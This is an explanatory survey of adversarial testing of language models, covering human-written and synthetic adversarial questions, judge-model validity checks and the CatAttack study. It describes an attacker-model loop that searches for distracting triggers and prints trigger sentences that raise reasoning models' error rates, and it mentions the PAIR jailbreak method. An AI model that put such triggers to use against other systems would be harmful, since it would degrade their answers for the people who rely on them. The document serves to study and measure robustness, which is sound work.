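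This result weakens the case for having people write word substitutions, but not for having them check the output. The workers trying to preserve sentiment failed to do so in 42% of their successful examples, and it took independent readers to discover this.

### A checked set grows old

The curated AdvGLUE examples were hard for the models of 2021. On QNLI, BERT's accuracy fell from 91.9% on ordinary examples to 39.8%, below the roughly 50% that guessing would give. ALBERT, the best model in the original comparison, fell from 95.3% to 63.8%. These scores partly reflect how Wang and colleagues chose the examples, since every automatically generated example had to fool models based on BERT and RoBERTa.

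Cao, Sun and colleagues argue that newer language models may be immune to some of these old examples. They propose repeating the whole process whenever a new model, dataset or attack appears. In their trial on Tibetan text, a program discarded heavily edited examples and three annotators rated the rest from 1 to 5. An example entered the test set only if all three gave it a 4 or 5. Repeating the process keeps the test current, but annotators have to read a new set of examples each time.

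Researchers still use fixed collections of adversarial examples. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), a study of compressed language models, measured robustness with AdvGLUE++, a successor to Adversarial GLUE whose examples come from TextFooler, TextBugger and similar attacks. A fixed set makes it easy to compare models, and its examples can be checked once and reused in many tests.

### How invalid examples distort a failure rate

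For a tester who wants a failure rate and doesn't need a clean set of examples, it isn't necessary to read everything. Let $f$ be the model's true failure rate on valid examples, $u$ the share of examples that are invalid, and $c$ the share of invalid examples on which the test marks the model wrong. The measured rate is

$$m = (1-u)f + uc$$

Suppose the true failure rate is 10%, 20% of the examples are invalid, and the test counts 80% of those as failures. Then

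$$m = 0.8 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.80 = 0.24$$

The test reports 24%, and two-thirds of the apparent failures come from invalid examples.

Invalid examples can also hide differences between models. When an edit changes the correct answer, the test marks a model wrong for giving the new correct answer, so a better model may have a higher $c$. If its true failure rate is 2% and $c$ is 95%, its measured failure rate is 20.6%, which is only slightly better than the first model's even though it makes a fifth as many real errors.

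A random sample can correct this. Suppose there are 10,000 examples. The test marks 2,400 as failures, of which 800 are valid, and 7,600 as passes, of which 7,200 are valid. The tester doesn't know the numbers of valid examples, so people read 200 random failures and 200 random passes. On average they will find that 67 of the failures and 189 of the passes are valid. Scaling these shares up to the full set gives

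$$\hat f = \frac{2{,}400 \times \tfrac{67}{200}}{2{,}400 \times \tfrac{67}{200} + 7{,}600 \times \tfrac{189}{200}} = \frac{804}{804 + 7{,}182} \approx 10\%$$

The margin of error is about 1.8 percentage points. Without this division, reading 400 examples drawn from the whole set would give a margin of about 3.3 points, because only about 32 of them would be valid failures.

Sampling the examples a model passed is also important. Jia and Liang, and later Marcus, read only examples on which a model had failed. That is enough to show why a model fails, but not how many valid examples the test contains. In the example above, someone who removed the invalid failures but still divided by 10,000 would report a failure rate of 8%.

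The correction is only as reliable as the readers' judgments, and on QNLI the readers often disagreed. It also identifies invalid examples only within the sample, so anyone who wants to train a model on the full set or publish it as a benchmark still has to deal with the invalid examples outside the sample.

### Judge models in place of annotators

A judge model could cheaply screen all 10,000 examples and discard those it classifies as invalid. How much this helps depends on the judge's sensitivity $q_1$, the share of valid examples it accepts, and its specificity $q_0$, the share of invalid examples it rejects. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating these rates from a calibration sample that both people and the judge have labelled.

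Take 1,000 examples of which 200 are invalid, and a judge with $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$. It accepts 720 valid examples and 60 invalid ones. If the model's true failure rate is again 10%, and the test counts 80% of invalid examples as failures, the measured rate on the accepted examples is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 720 + 0.80 \times 60}{780} \approx 15.4\%$$

The judge has removed most of the invalid examples, but the failure rate is still half as high again as it should be.

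The two error rates can also correct the judge's overall count. If it accepts a share $p$ of the examples, the true valid share $\theta$ is

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

In this case $p$ is 0.78 and the formula returns the correct value of 0.80. The formula is nearly useless with a weak judge. With $q_1 = 0.6$ and $q_0 = 0.5$, the judge should accept 58% of the same examples. If chance raises this to 60%, the estimated valid share jumps from 80% to 100%, because the denominator is only 0.1. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the same warning and advises testers to report both error rates. It also advises them to justify using one calibration sample for several models, since a judge may make different errors on each.

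Evidence from adversarial testing on a different task is discouraging. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined judges that decide whether a chatbot has complied with a harmful request. People labelled 6,642 responses from four language models under five kinds of attack. On a subset split equally between harmful and harmless responses, four widely used judges performed only slightly better than chance on average. Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the response. When the requests were unaltered, one judge correctly classified 45% of responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

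These figures overstate the problem for ordinary use. To save labour, people labelled only responses that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, so the set leaves out the many obvious refusals. The four judges are also specialised classifiers built on older models, so a strong general model of 2026 might do much better. Judging harm is also a different task from deciding whether a recorded answer still holds.

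Two of the study's findings probably matter for validity judges too. First, agreement between judges was a poor sign that they were right, since for some types of request they were almost unanimous and still consistently disagreed with people. Second, three judges with overall accuracies between 51% and 59% were only 17% to 30% accurate on responses that all the other judges got wrong, so adding judges gives less protection than it would if their errors were independent.

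An attack called Best-of-N generates many responses and keeps the one a judge rates most likely to be harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that people had confirmed as harmful.

A program that generates adversarial questions could exploit a validity judge in the same way. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 5% of invalid edits, and the program tries 20 different invalid edits of one question. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. An error rate measured on random edits would not reflect this, so the calibration sample has to come from the examples that the search returns.

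## Synthetic adversarial questions learned from human-written ones

In the attacks described so far, a program selects changes to an existing question or passage. People who write whole questions have more freedom. They can ask for a comparison, hint at a fact without stating it, or rely on common knowledge, and they can usually tell whether the question still has one answer. In adversarial data collection, the writer also sees a model's answer to each draft and can keep revising until the model fails.

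### Writing against a live model

For *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) recruited writers from Quizbowl, a quiz competition for schools and universities. Players interrupt as soon as they know the answer, so each question is a paragraph of clues ordered from obscure to easy. The writing interface showed the model's five best guesses and highlighted the words that contributed most to its answer.

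In the paper's worked example, a writer picks Johannes Brahms as the answer and begins with a clue that names Karl Ferdinand Pohl. The model answers "Brahms" almost at once, and the writer notices that Pohl's name appears in Brahms's Wikipedia article. The writer replaces the name with Pohl's job, archivist of the Vienna Musikverein, and the model's answer changes to "Chopin". After a later clue mentions "Variations on a Theme by Haydn", the model answers "Brahms" again. The writer then gives the title in German.

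In this way 115 people wrote 1,213 questions, 807 of them against a retrieval system, which works like a search engine, and 406 against a neural network. To check that the questions were fair, the researchers mixed 60 of them with 60 ordinary championship questions and read them all aloud to experienced players. The players got 89.7% of the new questions right and 84.2% of the ordinary ones, and interrupted earlier on the new ones.

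The questions were much harder for computers. A neural model that no writer had targeted fell from 54.1% accuracy to 32.4% on the questions written against the retrieval system. Another system had beaten an expert team 475–200 on ordinary questions, but it lost 300–30 to a comparable team on the new ones. Questions written against the neural network transferred less well and hardly affected the retrieval system.

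Wallace and colleagues read the edit histories of 100 questions to see what made them difficult. In 38%, the writer had reworded a familiar clue, and 25% required several steps of reasoning. One clue described a man whose memorial was the site of the "I Have a Dream" speech. The answer is Abraham Lincoln, but the model chose Martin Luther King Jr. Replacing words with synonyms would not produce a question like this. An automatic paraphrasing network, which changes sentence structure, gave valid results on only 3% of Quizbowl questions. However, 26% of the 100 edited questions contained facts absent from the training data, and the model may answer those wrongly because it lacks the knowledge rather than because it relies on a shortcut.

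### AdversarialQA

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts et al., 2020) applied the same idea to SQuAD passages, with crowdworkers in place of quiz enthusiasts. A worker writes a question and highlights the answer in the passage. The model then answers the question, and a program computes the F1 score between the two answers. If the score is above 40%, the model wins and the worker has to try again. The threshold keeps trivial mismatches from counting as model failures. For example, "New York City" scores 80% against "New York".

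Workers wrote questions to fool three models trained on SQuAD, and succeeded on 59.4% of attempts against BiDAF, 47.1% against BERT and 44.0% against RoBERTa. They produced 12,000 questions for each model, with 10,000 for training and 1,000 each for validation and testing. The full set of 36,000, called AdversarialQA, cost about $27,000, or 75 cents a question.

Three other people then answered each validation and test question, and the researchers kept a question if at least one of the three matched the writer's answer. Between 83% and 88% of the questions passed, and the rate was lowest for those written against RoBERTa. This check is much more lenient than Adversarial GLUE's, which required four votes out of five. On the test questions that passed, a randomly chosen validator still scored only 74 to 79 F1, compared with 86.8 for people on SQuAD. The 30,000 training questions did not go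 through this check.

The questions also tested different skills from SQuAD's. In samples of 100, the passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of SQuAD questions but only 8% of those written against BiDAF. The new questions used more paraphrase, and writers facing stronger models relied more on outside knowledge and on combining several facts.

Some of the failures were specific to one trained network. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT on the same data with a different random seed, the retrained model gave an exact match on 19.7% of the validation questions, all of which the original had answered incorrectly.

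### From 30,000 questions to 300,000

In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) used the AdversarialQA training questions to train a four-stage program that writes more adversarial questions.

It first selects passages from SQuAD's training set or from other Wikipedia articles. The team discarded any outside passage that shared eight consecutive words with the test data.

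It then proposes answers. Picking out names and dates is not enough, because people choose many kinds of phrases, and about 30% of their answers overlap with another one, as "Santa Clara" and "Santa Clara, California" do. The team therefore trained a RoBERTa network to score every possible phrase by its start and end together. For a passage $c$, the probability that the phrase from word $i$ to word $j$ would make a good answer is

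$$p(a_{ij}\mid c)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{s_i\cdot e_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $s_i$ is a list of $d$ numbers that represents word $i$ as a possible start, $e_j$ represents word $j$ as a possible end, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. Phrases that score above 0.5 go on to the next stage.

In the third stage, the language model BART receives the passage and one proposed answer and writes a question for that answer. The team trained it on the 30,000 AdversarialQA questions and 10,000 from SQuAD. The SQuAD questions came from the same passages as the adversarial ones, so that most of SQuAD's passages would be new to the model.

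The last stage filters the questions and corrects their answers. Six question-answering models, identical except for their random seeds, answer each question. If at least five give the intended answer, the question stays as it is. Otherwise, if at least two models agree on an answer, that answer becomes the recorded one. If no two models agree, the program discards the question.

### Which choices mattered

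To compare versions of the pipeline, the team trained RoBERTa on each version's questions alone and tested it on AdversarialQA. The table shows F1 averaged over the three test sets.

| Training questions | Number | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers picked by grammatical type, no filter | 999,034 | 38.3 |
| Answers picked by the trained network, no filter | 566,730 | 45.8 |
| Trained network, kept only if all six models gave the intended answer | 250,188 | 54.2 |
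| Trained network, with relabelling | 528,694 | 56.7 |
| Trained network, with relabelling and low-confidence answer phrases removed | 380,785 | 58.2 |
| Human-written SQuAD and AdversarialQA questions | 117,599 | 63.9 |

The largest set, which was unfiltered, gave the worst result. Discarding more than half of its questions raised the score by 8 points, and relabelling raised it further because it kept some questions that strict agreement would have removed. BART's decoding method made little difference.

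The generator's training data affected how often its questions were valid. The team read 30 questions from each version of the generator and judged 77% valid when it was trained on AdversarialQA alone, compared with 93% when it was also trained on SQuAD. Most of the invalid questions were good English but did not match the intended answer. For a passage on *Doctor Who* with the intended answer "Derek Jacobi", one version generated "Who replaced John Simm as the Tenth Doctor?" The best version produced 28 valid questions out of 30, which gives a Wilson interval of 79% to 98%. These samples were unfiltered, and the team gave no comparable figure for filtered questions.

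### New writers against the retrained models

For the final comparison, the team trained one model on 314,811 synthetic questions about SQuAD passages and then on the human-written questions. They trained a second model with another 1.5 million synthetic questions about other Wikipedia passages. The human adversarial training set has 30,000 questions, so the first model had about ten times as many synthetic questions and the second about sixty times as many.

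They then tested the models on AdversarialQA and on questions from new human writers. The program assigned each writer to one model at random. Writers could submit up to 50 questions and received 20 cents for each, plus 50 cents for each valid one that the model got wrong. An expert checked every apparent failure. The last column averages the writers' individual success rates so a few prolific writers do not dominate it.

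| Training data | AdversarialQA, mean F1 | Writers | New questions | Model fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 44.6 | 33 | 705 | 20.7% |
| SQuAD and AdversarialQA | 63.9 | 40 | 798 | 17.6% |
| Both, plus 314,811 synthetic questions | 67.4 | 32 | 820 | 8.8% |
| Both, plus about 1.8 million synthetic questions | 67.6 | 30 | 769 | 12.3% |

The abstract reports a 3.7 F1 improvement on AdversarialQA, which matches the rise from 63.9 to 67.6. The first 314,811 synthetic questions added 3.5 points, and the next 1.5 million added only 0.2. More human questions of the same kind might not have helped much either, since increasing the human adversarial data from 8,000 to 10,000 examples added only 0.5 F1.

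Synthetic data also improved results on nine of the twelve sets in MRQA, a collection of question-answering tests from sources such as news, trivia and biomedical articles. The gains ranged from 0.1 F1 on Natural Questions, which uses real search queries, to 8.8 on SearchQA. On TriviaQA, one of the other three sets, the score fell from 70.8 to 65.5 for the model trained with the most synthetic data, although Bartolo and colleagues wrote that performance on those three sets did not drop significantly.

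The experiment with new writers is the strongest evidence that the synthetic questions helped. Across all questions, writers fooled the model 15.5% of the time when it was trained without synthetic data and 6.7% of the time when it was trained with the smaller synthetic set. If the questions were independent, the margin of error on this 8.8-point difference would be about 3 points. The true margin is wider because each writer contributed about 20 to 25 questions on average, but it would have to nearly triple for the interval to include zero. The experiment is too small to show whether the additional 1.5 million questions helped or hurt.

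Adding the human-written AdversarialQA questions to the training data raised the mean F1 on AdversarialQA's own test set by 19 points but reduced the live fooling rate by only 3. The test questions came from the same collection process as the training questions, so some of the 19 points may reflect familiarity with that style of question.

### What has been scaled

The pipeline is scalable because nobody writes or checks individual questions. But it produces training data, and many of its questions may not be adversarial examples. The generator does not test its questions on a target model, and the filter favours questions that existing models can answer. For every question that passed the filter, at least two of the six models had already given the recorded answer.

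As with judge models, agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right, especially among six networks of the same design. Agreement between two of them is enough to relabel a question, even if the other four each give a different answer. The hardest valid questions are the most likely to be lost or mislabelled, because when the models fail on a question, the program either discards it or gives it a wrong answer. Such errors are more tolerable in training data than in a test, and relabelling did improve the trained model.

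The generator imitates the kinds of failure that people had already found, so there is little reason to expect it to reveal new ones. It can write similar questions about passages that no worker had covered, and the live experiment suggests that models learned something broader from these questions than BiDAF did from AddSent's unrepaired sentences. To find out whether their models had become more robust, the team still had to pay 135 people to write 3,092 questions.

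### Assistants for human writers

Later the same year, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Models in the Loop*, argued that the fully automatic pipeline limits diversity, because no person adds anything new to the generated questions. They also saw no guarantee that the questions would work against other models. They proposed using the generator as an assistant that suggests a question, and sometimes an answer, for a human writer to accept, edit or reject.

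The team compared twenty ways of collecting questions and gathered 2,000 questions with each. Three people checked every question. Writers tried to fool an ELECTRA network trained with the earlier synthetic data. The table shows three of the adversarial versions. In two of them, an assistant trained on AdversarialQA suggested both questions and answers.

| | Median time per question | Model fooled | Time per valid question that fooled the model |
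|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 61.5 seconds | 1.9% | 81 minutes |
| Assistant suggests its most probable questions | 38.5 seconds | 5.6% | 16 minutes |
| Assistant suggests questions the model fails on | 44.2 seconds | 9.5% | 11 minutes |

At these rates, collecting 10,000 valid questions that fool the model would take about 13,500 hours without help and 1,900 hours with the best assistant. Each question still needs a human writer, so the method isn't strictly scalable, but it makes writers about seven times as productive.

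The suggestions may narrow what people write. Compared with training on unassisted adversarial questions, training on assisted questions improved F1 by up to 6.1 points on the AdversarialQA questions written against BERT. On MRQA, however, training on any of the fifteen assisted adversarial versions gave a lower F1 (54.5 to 58.4) than training on the unassisted one (58.8). Bartolo and colleagues emphasised the gains and described the results on the other tests as comparable.

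### Language models as question writers

More recent methods use general language models to write hard questions without copying a set of human adversarial ones. The main difficulty is getting a reliable answer to a question that the model may not be able to solve. In *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation*, Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau (2025) dealt with this by creating the answer first and then hiding parts of it in a long text.

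In the 2025 study's document-based test, GPT-4o invents a user, such as a graduate student asking how to refuse a rent increase, and writes an answer with several points. It also writes answers to similar questions, such as how to raise the rent on a sublet flat, then spreads all the points across several long documents. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, checks each document separately to make sure it includes the points assigned to it and nothing else that would answer the question. These checks are easier than answering the full question. The best model tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro, answered 63% of the 671 questions correctly.

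A judge model graded those answers and agreed with the majority of three people in 91 of 100 sampled cases. This figure doesn't measure whether the recorded answers were right, and Patel and colleagues concede that some questions are probably ambiguous or have wrong answers. Simply asking a model for harder problems was clearly worse. They found errors in 34 of the 100 mathematics problems they read that were made that way.

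Their selection procedure may also have increased the share of errors. They began with 1,000 document-based questions and randomly discarded half of those that GPT-4o-mini had answered correctly twice. If 50 of the original questions had wrong recorded answers and the model was marked wrong on all 50, the share of invalid questions would have risen from 5% to 7.5%.

In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro write multiple-choice questions from textbooks on machine learning and finance. Gemini first built a chain of solution steps, then wrote a question that required them. Claude Opus 4.6 checked each step and each wrong option, and Gemini repaired any faults. The process produced 1,854 questions for $515, or 28 cents each. Even the best model got 28% to 50% of them wrong, depending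 on the subject.

Experts solved a random sample of 202 questions and found 3 wrong recorded answers. They also checked 88 questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently failed, where errors in the recorded answers should be most common, and found only 2. The Wilson interval for that rate is 0.6% to 7.9%, so nearly all the apparent failures were real. Each question took an expert about 24 minutes, so checking all of them would take about 740 hours. The correct answers are not obvious to an ordinary reader, so these are hard questions rather than adversarial examples in the narrow sense.

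The best model at answering questions is not necessarily the best at writing them. In *BenchBench*, Zheng (2026) had several language models design tests and found a correlation of only about 0.37 between design ability and answering ability. Tests with more invalid questions also tended to be worse at distinguishing strong models from weak ones, with a correlation of about −0.62.

If questions become too hard for experts to solve, people can still check specific objections to an answer. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) had eight language models write mathematics questions and answer them. A question enters the test only if the answer from the model that wrote it survives criticism from all the other models. A critic has to point to a specific fault, such as a step that a counterexample disproves. Other models judge the objection, and if they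 disagree, a person decides that point without assessing the whole solution.

Unlike the six-model filter of 2021, this procedure does not require other models to reach the same answer, so it can admit a question that only its writer can solve. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that an answer that survives criticism can still be wrong if every critic missed the error. The procedure also needs more human work as disputed objections increase, unless models replace the human judges. When the team used weaker models as judges, the rankings stayed consistent.

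## CatAttack: language models that search for distracting sentences

A language model can also look for text to add to an existing question so that the recorded answer still applies. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) did this with mathematics problems in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*. Their program, CatAttack, searches for short, irrelevant additions that make a model get a problem wrong. The best-known one is "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives."

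CatAttack targeted reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Its main target was R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

### Attacker, proxy and judge

CatAttack adapts PAIR, a method in which one language model keeps revising a request until a chatbot complies with something it should refuse. In CatAttack, OpenAI's GPT-4o alters the questions, DeepSeek V3 answers them, and a judge model grades the answers.

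In each round, the attacker receives the original question, its recorded answer, and a history of the failed attempts with V3's replies. It is instructed to leave the original words alone and add a few words or symbols before or after them. It analyzes V3's last reply, writes a new version of the question, critiques that version, and revises it in light of the critique. V3 answers the revised version, and the judge compares V3's answer with the recorded one, accepting equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2. If the answers match, the attempt goes into the history and a new round begins. The loop ends when V3 gives a wrong answer or after 20 rounds.

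V3 is a proxy for R1. It belongs to the same model family but answers without the long chains of reasoning that make R1 slow and expensive to query thousands of times. Rajeev and colleagues also tried reasoning models as the attacker, but the models' chains of reasoning filled the context window long before the 20 rounds ended.

The loop needs no gradients and stops after 20 queries per question, compared with thousands for AddAny. For the 1,618 questions in the main experiment, that comes to about 21,000 to 32,000 runs of V3.

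The critique is the loop's only safeguard of validity, but it is weak. Rajeev and colleagues introduced it because the attacker often added misleading numbers relevant to the question. The attacker criticises its own text and is instructed to report whether any word of the original question has changed. The instructions describe additional text at either end as "definitely fine", but such text can change the correct answer. If a problem asks for a shop's profit, adding "The shop also pays $200 a month in rent" would pass this check.

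The CatAttack paper also describes its method as needing no recorded answers, which is true only of applying a finished sentence to new problems. The search needs them both in the attacker's instructions and for the judge.

### From 2,000 questions to about 55 errors

Rajeev and colleagues started with 2,000 problems from several collections, ranging from school exercises to olympiad questions. They dropped the 382 that V3 got wrong without any attack and ran the loop on the rest.

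| Stage | Questions left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 2,000 | |
| V3 answered the original correctly | 1,618 | 81% |
| V3 failed within 20 rounds | 574 | 35% |
| R1 also failed on the altered question | 114 | 20% |
| People judged the meaning unchanged | about 68 | 60% |
| People confirmed that R1's answer was wrong | about 55 | 80% |

The 35% success rate is hard to interpret because V3 had up to 20 chances to make a mistake. Suppose that the added text had no effect at all, and that V3 got each question wrong 2.2% of the time by chance. The probability of at least one error in 20 rounds would be

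$$1-(1-0.022)^{20} \approx 36\%$$

The real chance of error surely varies between questions. If the errors were concentrated on a few hard ones, the average would have to be higher than 2.2% to produce the same result. But V3 had failed on 19% of the original sample, so it could probably have easily failed on many of the questions it got right. To separate the attacker's contribution from luck, one could run the same loop with harmless additions, such as an extra blank line, and count how often V3 fails within 20 rounds. The paper has no such comparison.

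The transfer to R1 has a similar gap, because Rajeev and colleagues don't report how R1 did on the 574 original questions. In their later test, R1 missed 1.5% of unaltered problems. At that rate it would miss about nine of the 574, but those questions were selected because V3 failed on them, so they are probably harder than average. A smaller model trained on R1's output, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, failed on about half of the altered questions.

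The manual check found that about 46 of the 114 apparent successes against R1 had a changed meaning that the critique had missed. In roughly 14 others, the meaning was intact and R1's answer agreed with the human solution, so either the judge had misgraded it or the recorded answer was wrong. Fewer than half, about 55, were real errors on valid questions, or 3.4% of the 1,618 questions that entered the loop. Invalid examples were far rarer under AddSent, whose sentences crowdworkers had filtered.

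### Three sentences for every problem

Rajeev and colleagues then looked through the successful questions for additions that did not depend on the original problem, and picked three to use as triggers. Their released code, Collinear AI's *CatAttack*, keeps this step. The user reads the generated sentences and copies the best ones into a file by hand.

People make this selection only once, so the triggers are scalable. A test set made directly from the loop's output would not be scalable, because someone would have to find the invalid questions in it.

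The paper illustrates each trigger with a problem and the answers given before and after the trigger was added. All of these answers, including those in the famous cat example, came from V3, which is not a reasoning model.

| Trigger | Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments." | A shop's monthly revenue | 4,000 | 4,625 |
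| "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives." | The chance of at least 10 heads in 12 coin flips, if the first two are heads | 7/128 | 7/32 |
| "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" | Bob's weight in pounds | 171.43 | 160 |

The coin problem is a clearly valid adversarial example. At least eight of the remaining ten flips must be heads, which can happen in 45 + 10 + 1 = 56 of 1,024 ways, a probability of 7/128. The sentence about cats doesn't affect this probability, so the answer 7/32 is wrong.

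The shop problem is less clear. Kim spends $25,000 to open a shop, has expenses of $1,500 a month, and takes ten months to earn the money back. She needs a profit of $2,500 a month, so her monthly revenue is $4,000. But if she follows the advice and saves 20% of her profit, she needs a profit of $2,500 ÷ 0.8 = $3,125 to have $2,500 left. Her revenue is then $4,625, which is the answer V3 gave. V3 seems to have treated the advice as a condition of the problem. Most people would probably ignore it, but a sentence about saving part of one's earnings is not obviously irrelevant to a problem about earnings. It would be clearly irrelevant to a geometry problem. Checking a trigger once is therefore not quite enough to show that it is valid for every problem, and it would be better for testers not to add a trigger to problems on the same subject.

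The weight problem looks like a different kind of mistake. Jim and Bob weigh 200 pounds together, and subtracting three times Jim's weight from Bob's leaves a quarter of Bob's. The right answer is 160, with Jim at 40, since 160 − 120 = 40, which is a quarter of 160. The table therefore shows the trigger turning a wrong answer into a right one. The two answers may be in the wrong order, which would fit the trigger, since 171.43 is close to 175. Otherwise the recorded answer was wrong, and the loop counted V3's correct solution as a success.

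### Whether the error rate tripled

To measure the triggers' effect on reasoning models, Rajeev and colleagues drew 225 problems from the nine sources in NuminaMath, a large collection of mathematics problems. They gave each problem to R1 and the distilled model with and without each trigger. The table lists the triggers in the order of the examples above, which appears to match the paper's numbering.

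| | R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without a trigger | 1.5% | about 2.8% |
| Savings advice | 1.7 times as many | 1.94 times |
| Cat fact | 1.0 times | 1.24 times |
| "Around 175" | 2.0 times | 1.24 times |
| Errors with at least one of the three | 4.5% | 8.0% |

The abstract reports an increase of more than 300% in the likelihood of a wrong answer. A rise from 1.5% to 4.5% is an increase of 200%, or three times the original rate. More importantly, the two percentages may not be comparable. The combined figure counts a problem as a failure if any of the three triggers produced an error, so the model has at least three chances to fail. If three ordinary attempts each have an independent 1.5% chance of error, the probability that at least one goes wrong is

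$$1-(1-0.015)^3 \approx 4.4\%$$

The same calculation for the distilled model gives 8.3%. The reported rates, 4.5% and 8.0%, are almost exactly what three sentences with no effect would produce under this assumption.

Whether the assumption fits depends on how the team calculated the baseline. They state that the 1.5% comes from ten runs per question, but not whether it is the average error rate over those runs or the share of problems that R1 missed at least once. In the second case, R1 had ten chances to miss each problem in the baseline but only three with the triggers, one for each. Its error rate per run would then be about 0.15%, and three triggers that had no effect would give about 0.45%, so the observed 4.5% would be a large effect.

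An average seems more likely. Rajeev and colleagues also write that they ran each prompt six times and averaged the increase, and the released code compares accuracy with and without a trigger, using six runs per sentence "for averaging". The result without any real effect could then lie anywhere from 1.5%, if R1 always failed on the same few problems and extra attempts added no new failures, to 4.4%, if its errors were scattered at random. Real errors fall somewhere in between, so part of the tripling is probably an artefact of counting, but the published numbers aren't enough to work out how much.

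The six runs per trigger add another uncertainty. If one error in six runs was enough for a trigger to count as successful, the model had 18 chances to fail instead of three. A fair comparison would run the original problem as many times as the three triggers combined and count errors the same way.

If the rates for single triggers are also averages, they avoid the problem of three chances. A single trigger multiplies R1's errors by 1.6 on average, which would raise its error rate from 1.5% to about 2.4%, or about two more wrong answers among 225 problems. The average multiplier for the distilled model is about 1.5.

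Such small numbers are also uncertain. The paper's error rates for individual sources are all multiples of 0.5% and add up to the distilled model's combined rate of 8.0%, which suggests that the final test had about 200 problems. R1's rates would then correspond to 3 and 9 problems. If each problem counts once, the Wilson intervals are 0.5% to 4.3% without a trigger and 2.4% to 8.3% with any of the three, so they overlap. Repeated runs reduce the noise within each problem but don't increase the number of problems.

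The claim about the cat sentence has even less support. According to the abstract, adding it to any problem more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. The results show no change on R1 and an increase of about a quarter on the distilled model. They would contradict the abstract even if the triggers were in a different order in the table, because none of the six multipliers is greater than 2.0. The Decoder's *"Cat attack" on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is* went further than the abstract. It attributed the sharp rise in errors to "just one ordinary sentence" and gave the cat fact as its example of a phrase that triples error rates.

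### Longer answers

The triggers also made some answers longer, and longer answers are slower and more expensive to generate even when they are correct. The table gives the share of answers that were longer than a given multiple of the model's answer to the original problem.

| Model | More than 1.5 times | More than 2 times | More than 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 26.4% | 9.9% | 1.3% |
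| OpenAI o3-mini | 16.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 28.0% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.2% | 32.5% | 15.3% |

The paper reports only these lengths for o1 and o3-mini, and no error rates. The claim in its introduction that lengths doubled in at least 16% of cases holds only for the two DeepSeek models.

The length figures also lack a baseline. A reasoning model's answers to the same question can vary in length from run to run, so some would exceed 1.5 times the original length even if the question were unchanged. The team does not report how often this happens. A fairer test would measure that rate by running each unaltered question twice, then subtract it from the reported figures.

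One of R1's printed answers does show a trigger influencing the result. The problem concerns a triangle in which a circle cuts one side into two parts of whole-number length, and the correct answer is 61. R1 solved the original in 2,346 tokens, but used 16,420 when "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" was added at the end. It multiplied the wrong pair of lengths, reached a contradiction, noted that "the problem suggests the answer could be around 175", and gave 175 as its final answer. The trigger may not have caused the first mistake, but R1 treated it as evidence after reaching the contradiction.

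### Later tests of irrelevant text

Rajeev and colleagues presented a later version of the work at COLM, a 2025 conference on language models. According to Weights & Biases' *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?*, this version used 1,000 problems from GSM8K and added instruction-following models such as Mistral and Phi-4. Some models became up to 700% more likely to answer wrongly. The larger test set is an improvement, but the account doesn't give the error rates, so this eightfold increase could mean a rise from 0.5% to 4% or from 5% to 40%.

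As a defence, the team also tried telling models to ignore unrelated statements, which reduced the errors without eliminating them. Further training made some models more robust, but triggers absent from the training data still caused failures. BiDAF had shown the same weakness after training on AddSent.

The following three tests from 2026 show how newer models handle irrelevant text, though none uses CatAttack's sentences. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) has the most careful baseline of the three. It uses 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with and without a red herring, a passage that looks relevant but isn't needed for the solution. Each of 38 models answered both versions five times, with and without a request for an explanation. Every condition had the same number of runs and the analysis used averages, so a difference between conditions could not come from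 extra chances to fail.

Adding the red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points (plus or minus about 5), from 58.7% on the original problems. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse, and the most affected lost 27.3 points. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but did not reduce the drop. Models that reason by default lost about as much as models that cannot reason. On average, the models also rated the altered problems as easier than the originals.

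This effect looks smaller than CatAttack's when measured as a ratio, since the share of wrong answers rose only by a factor of 1.3. But it added one error for every eight answers, while the tripling of R1's error rate added one for every 33. The same number of added errors produces a larger ratio when the model rarely fails without an attack.

The red herrings differ from the cat sentence in ways that could explain the errors they cause. Half of them have at least 37 words, and they concern the same subject as the problem. These differences also make it harder to be sure that the red herrings leave the answer unchanged, as Akimitsu intended. Few people can check, because Akimitsu keeps the problems out of training data by sharing them only with researchers who agree not to republish them. Akimitsu found that the red herrings misled strong and weak models alike. This would happen if a few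 passages suggested a different reading of the problem, but it is equally compatible with a real weakness in the models that reasoning does not fix.

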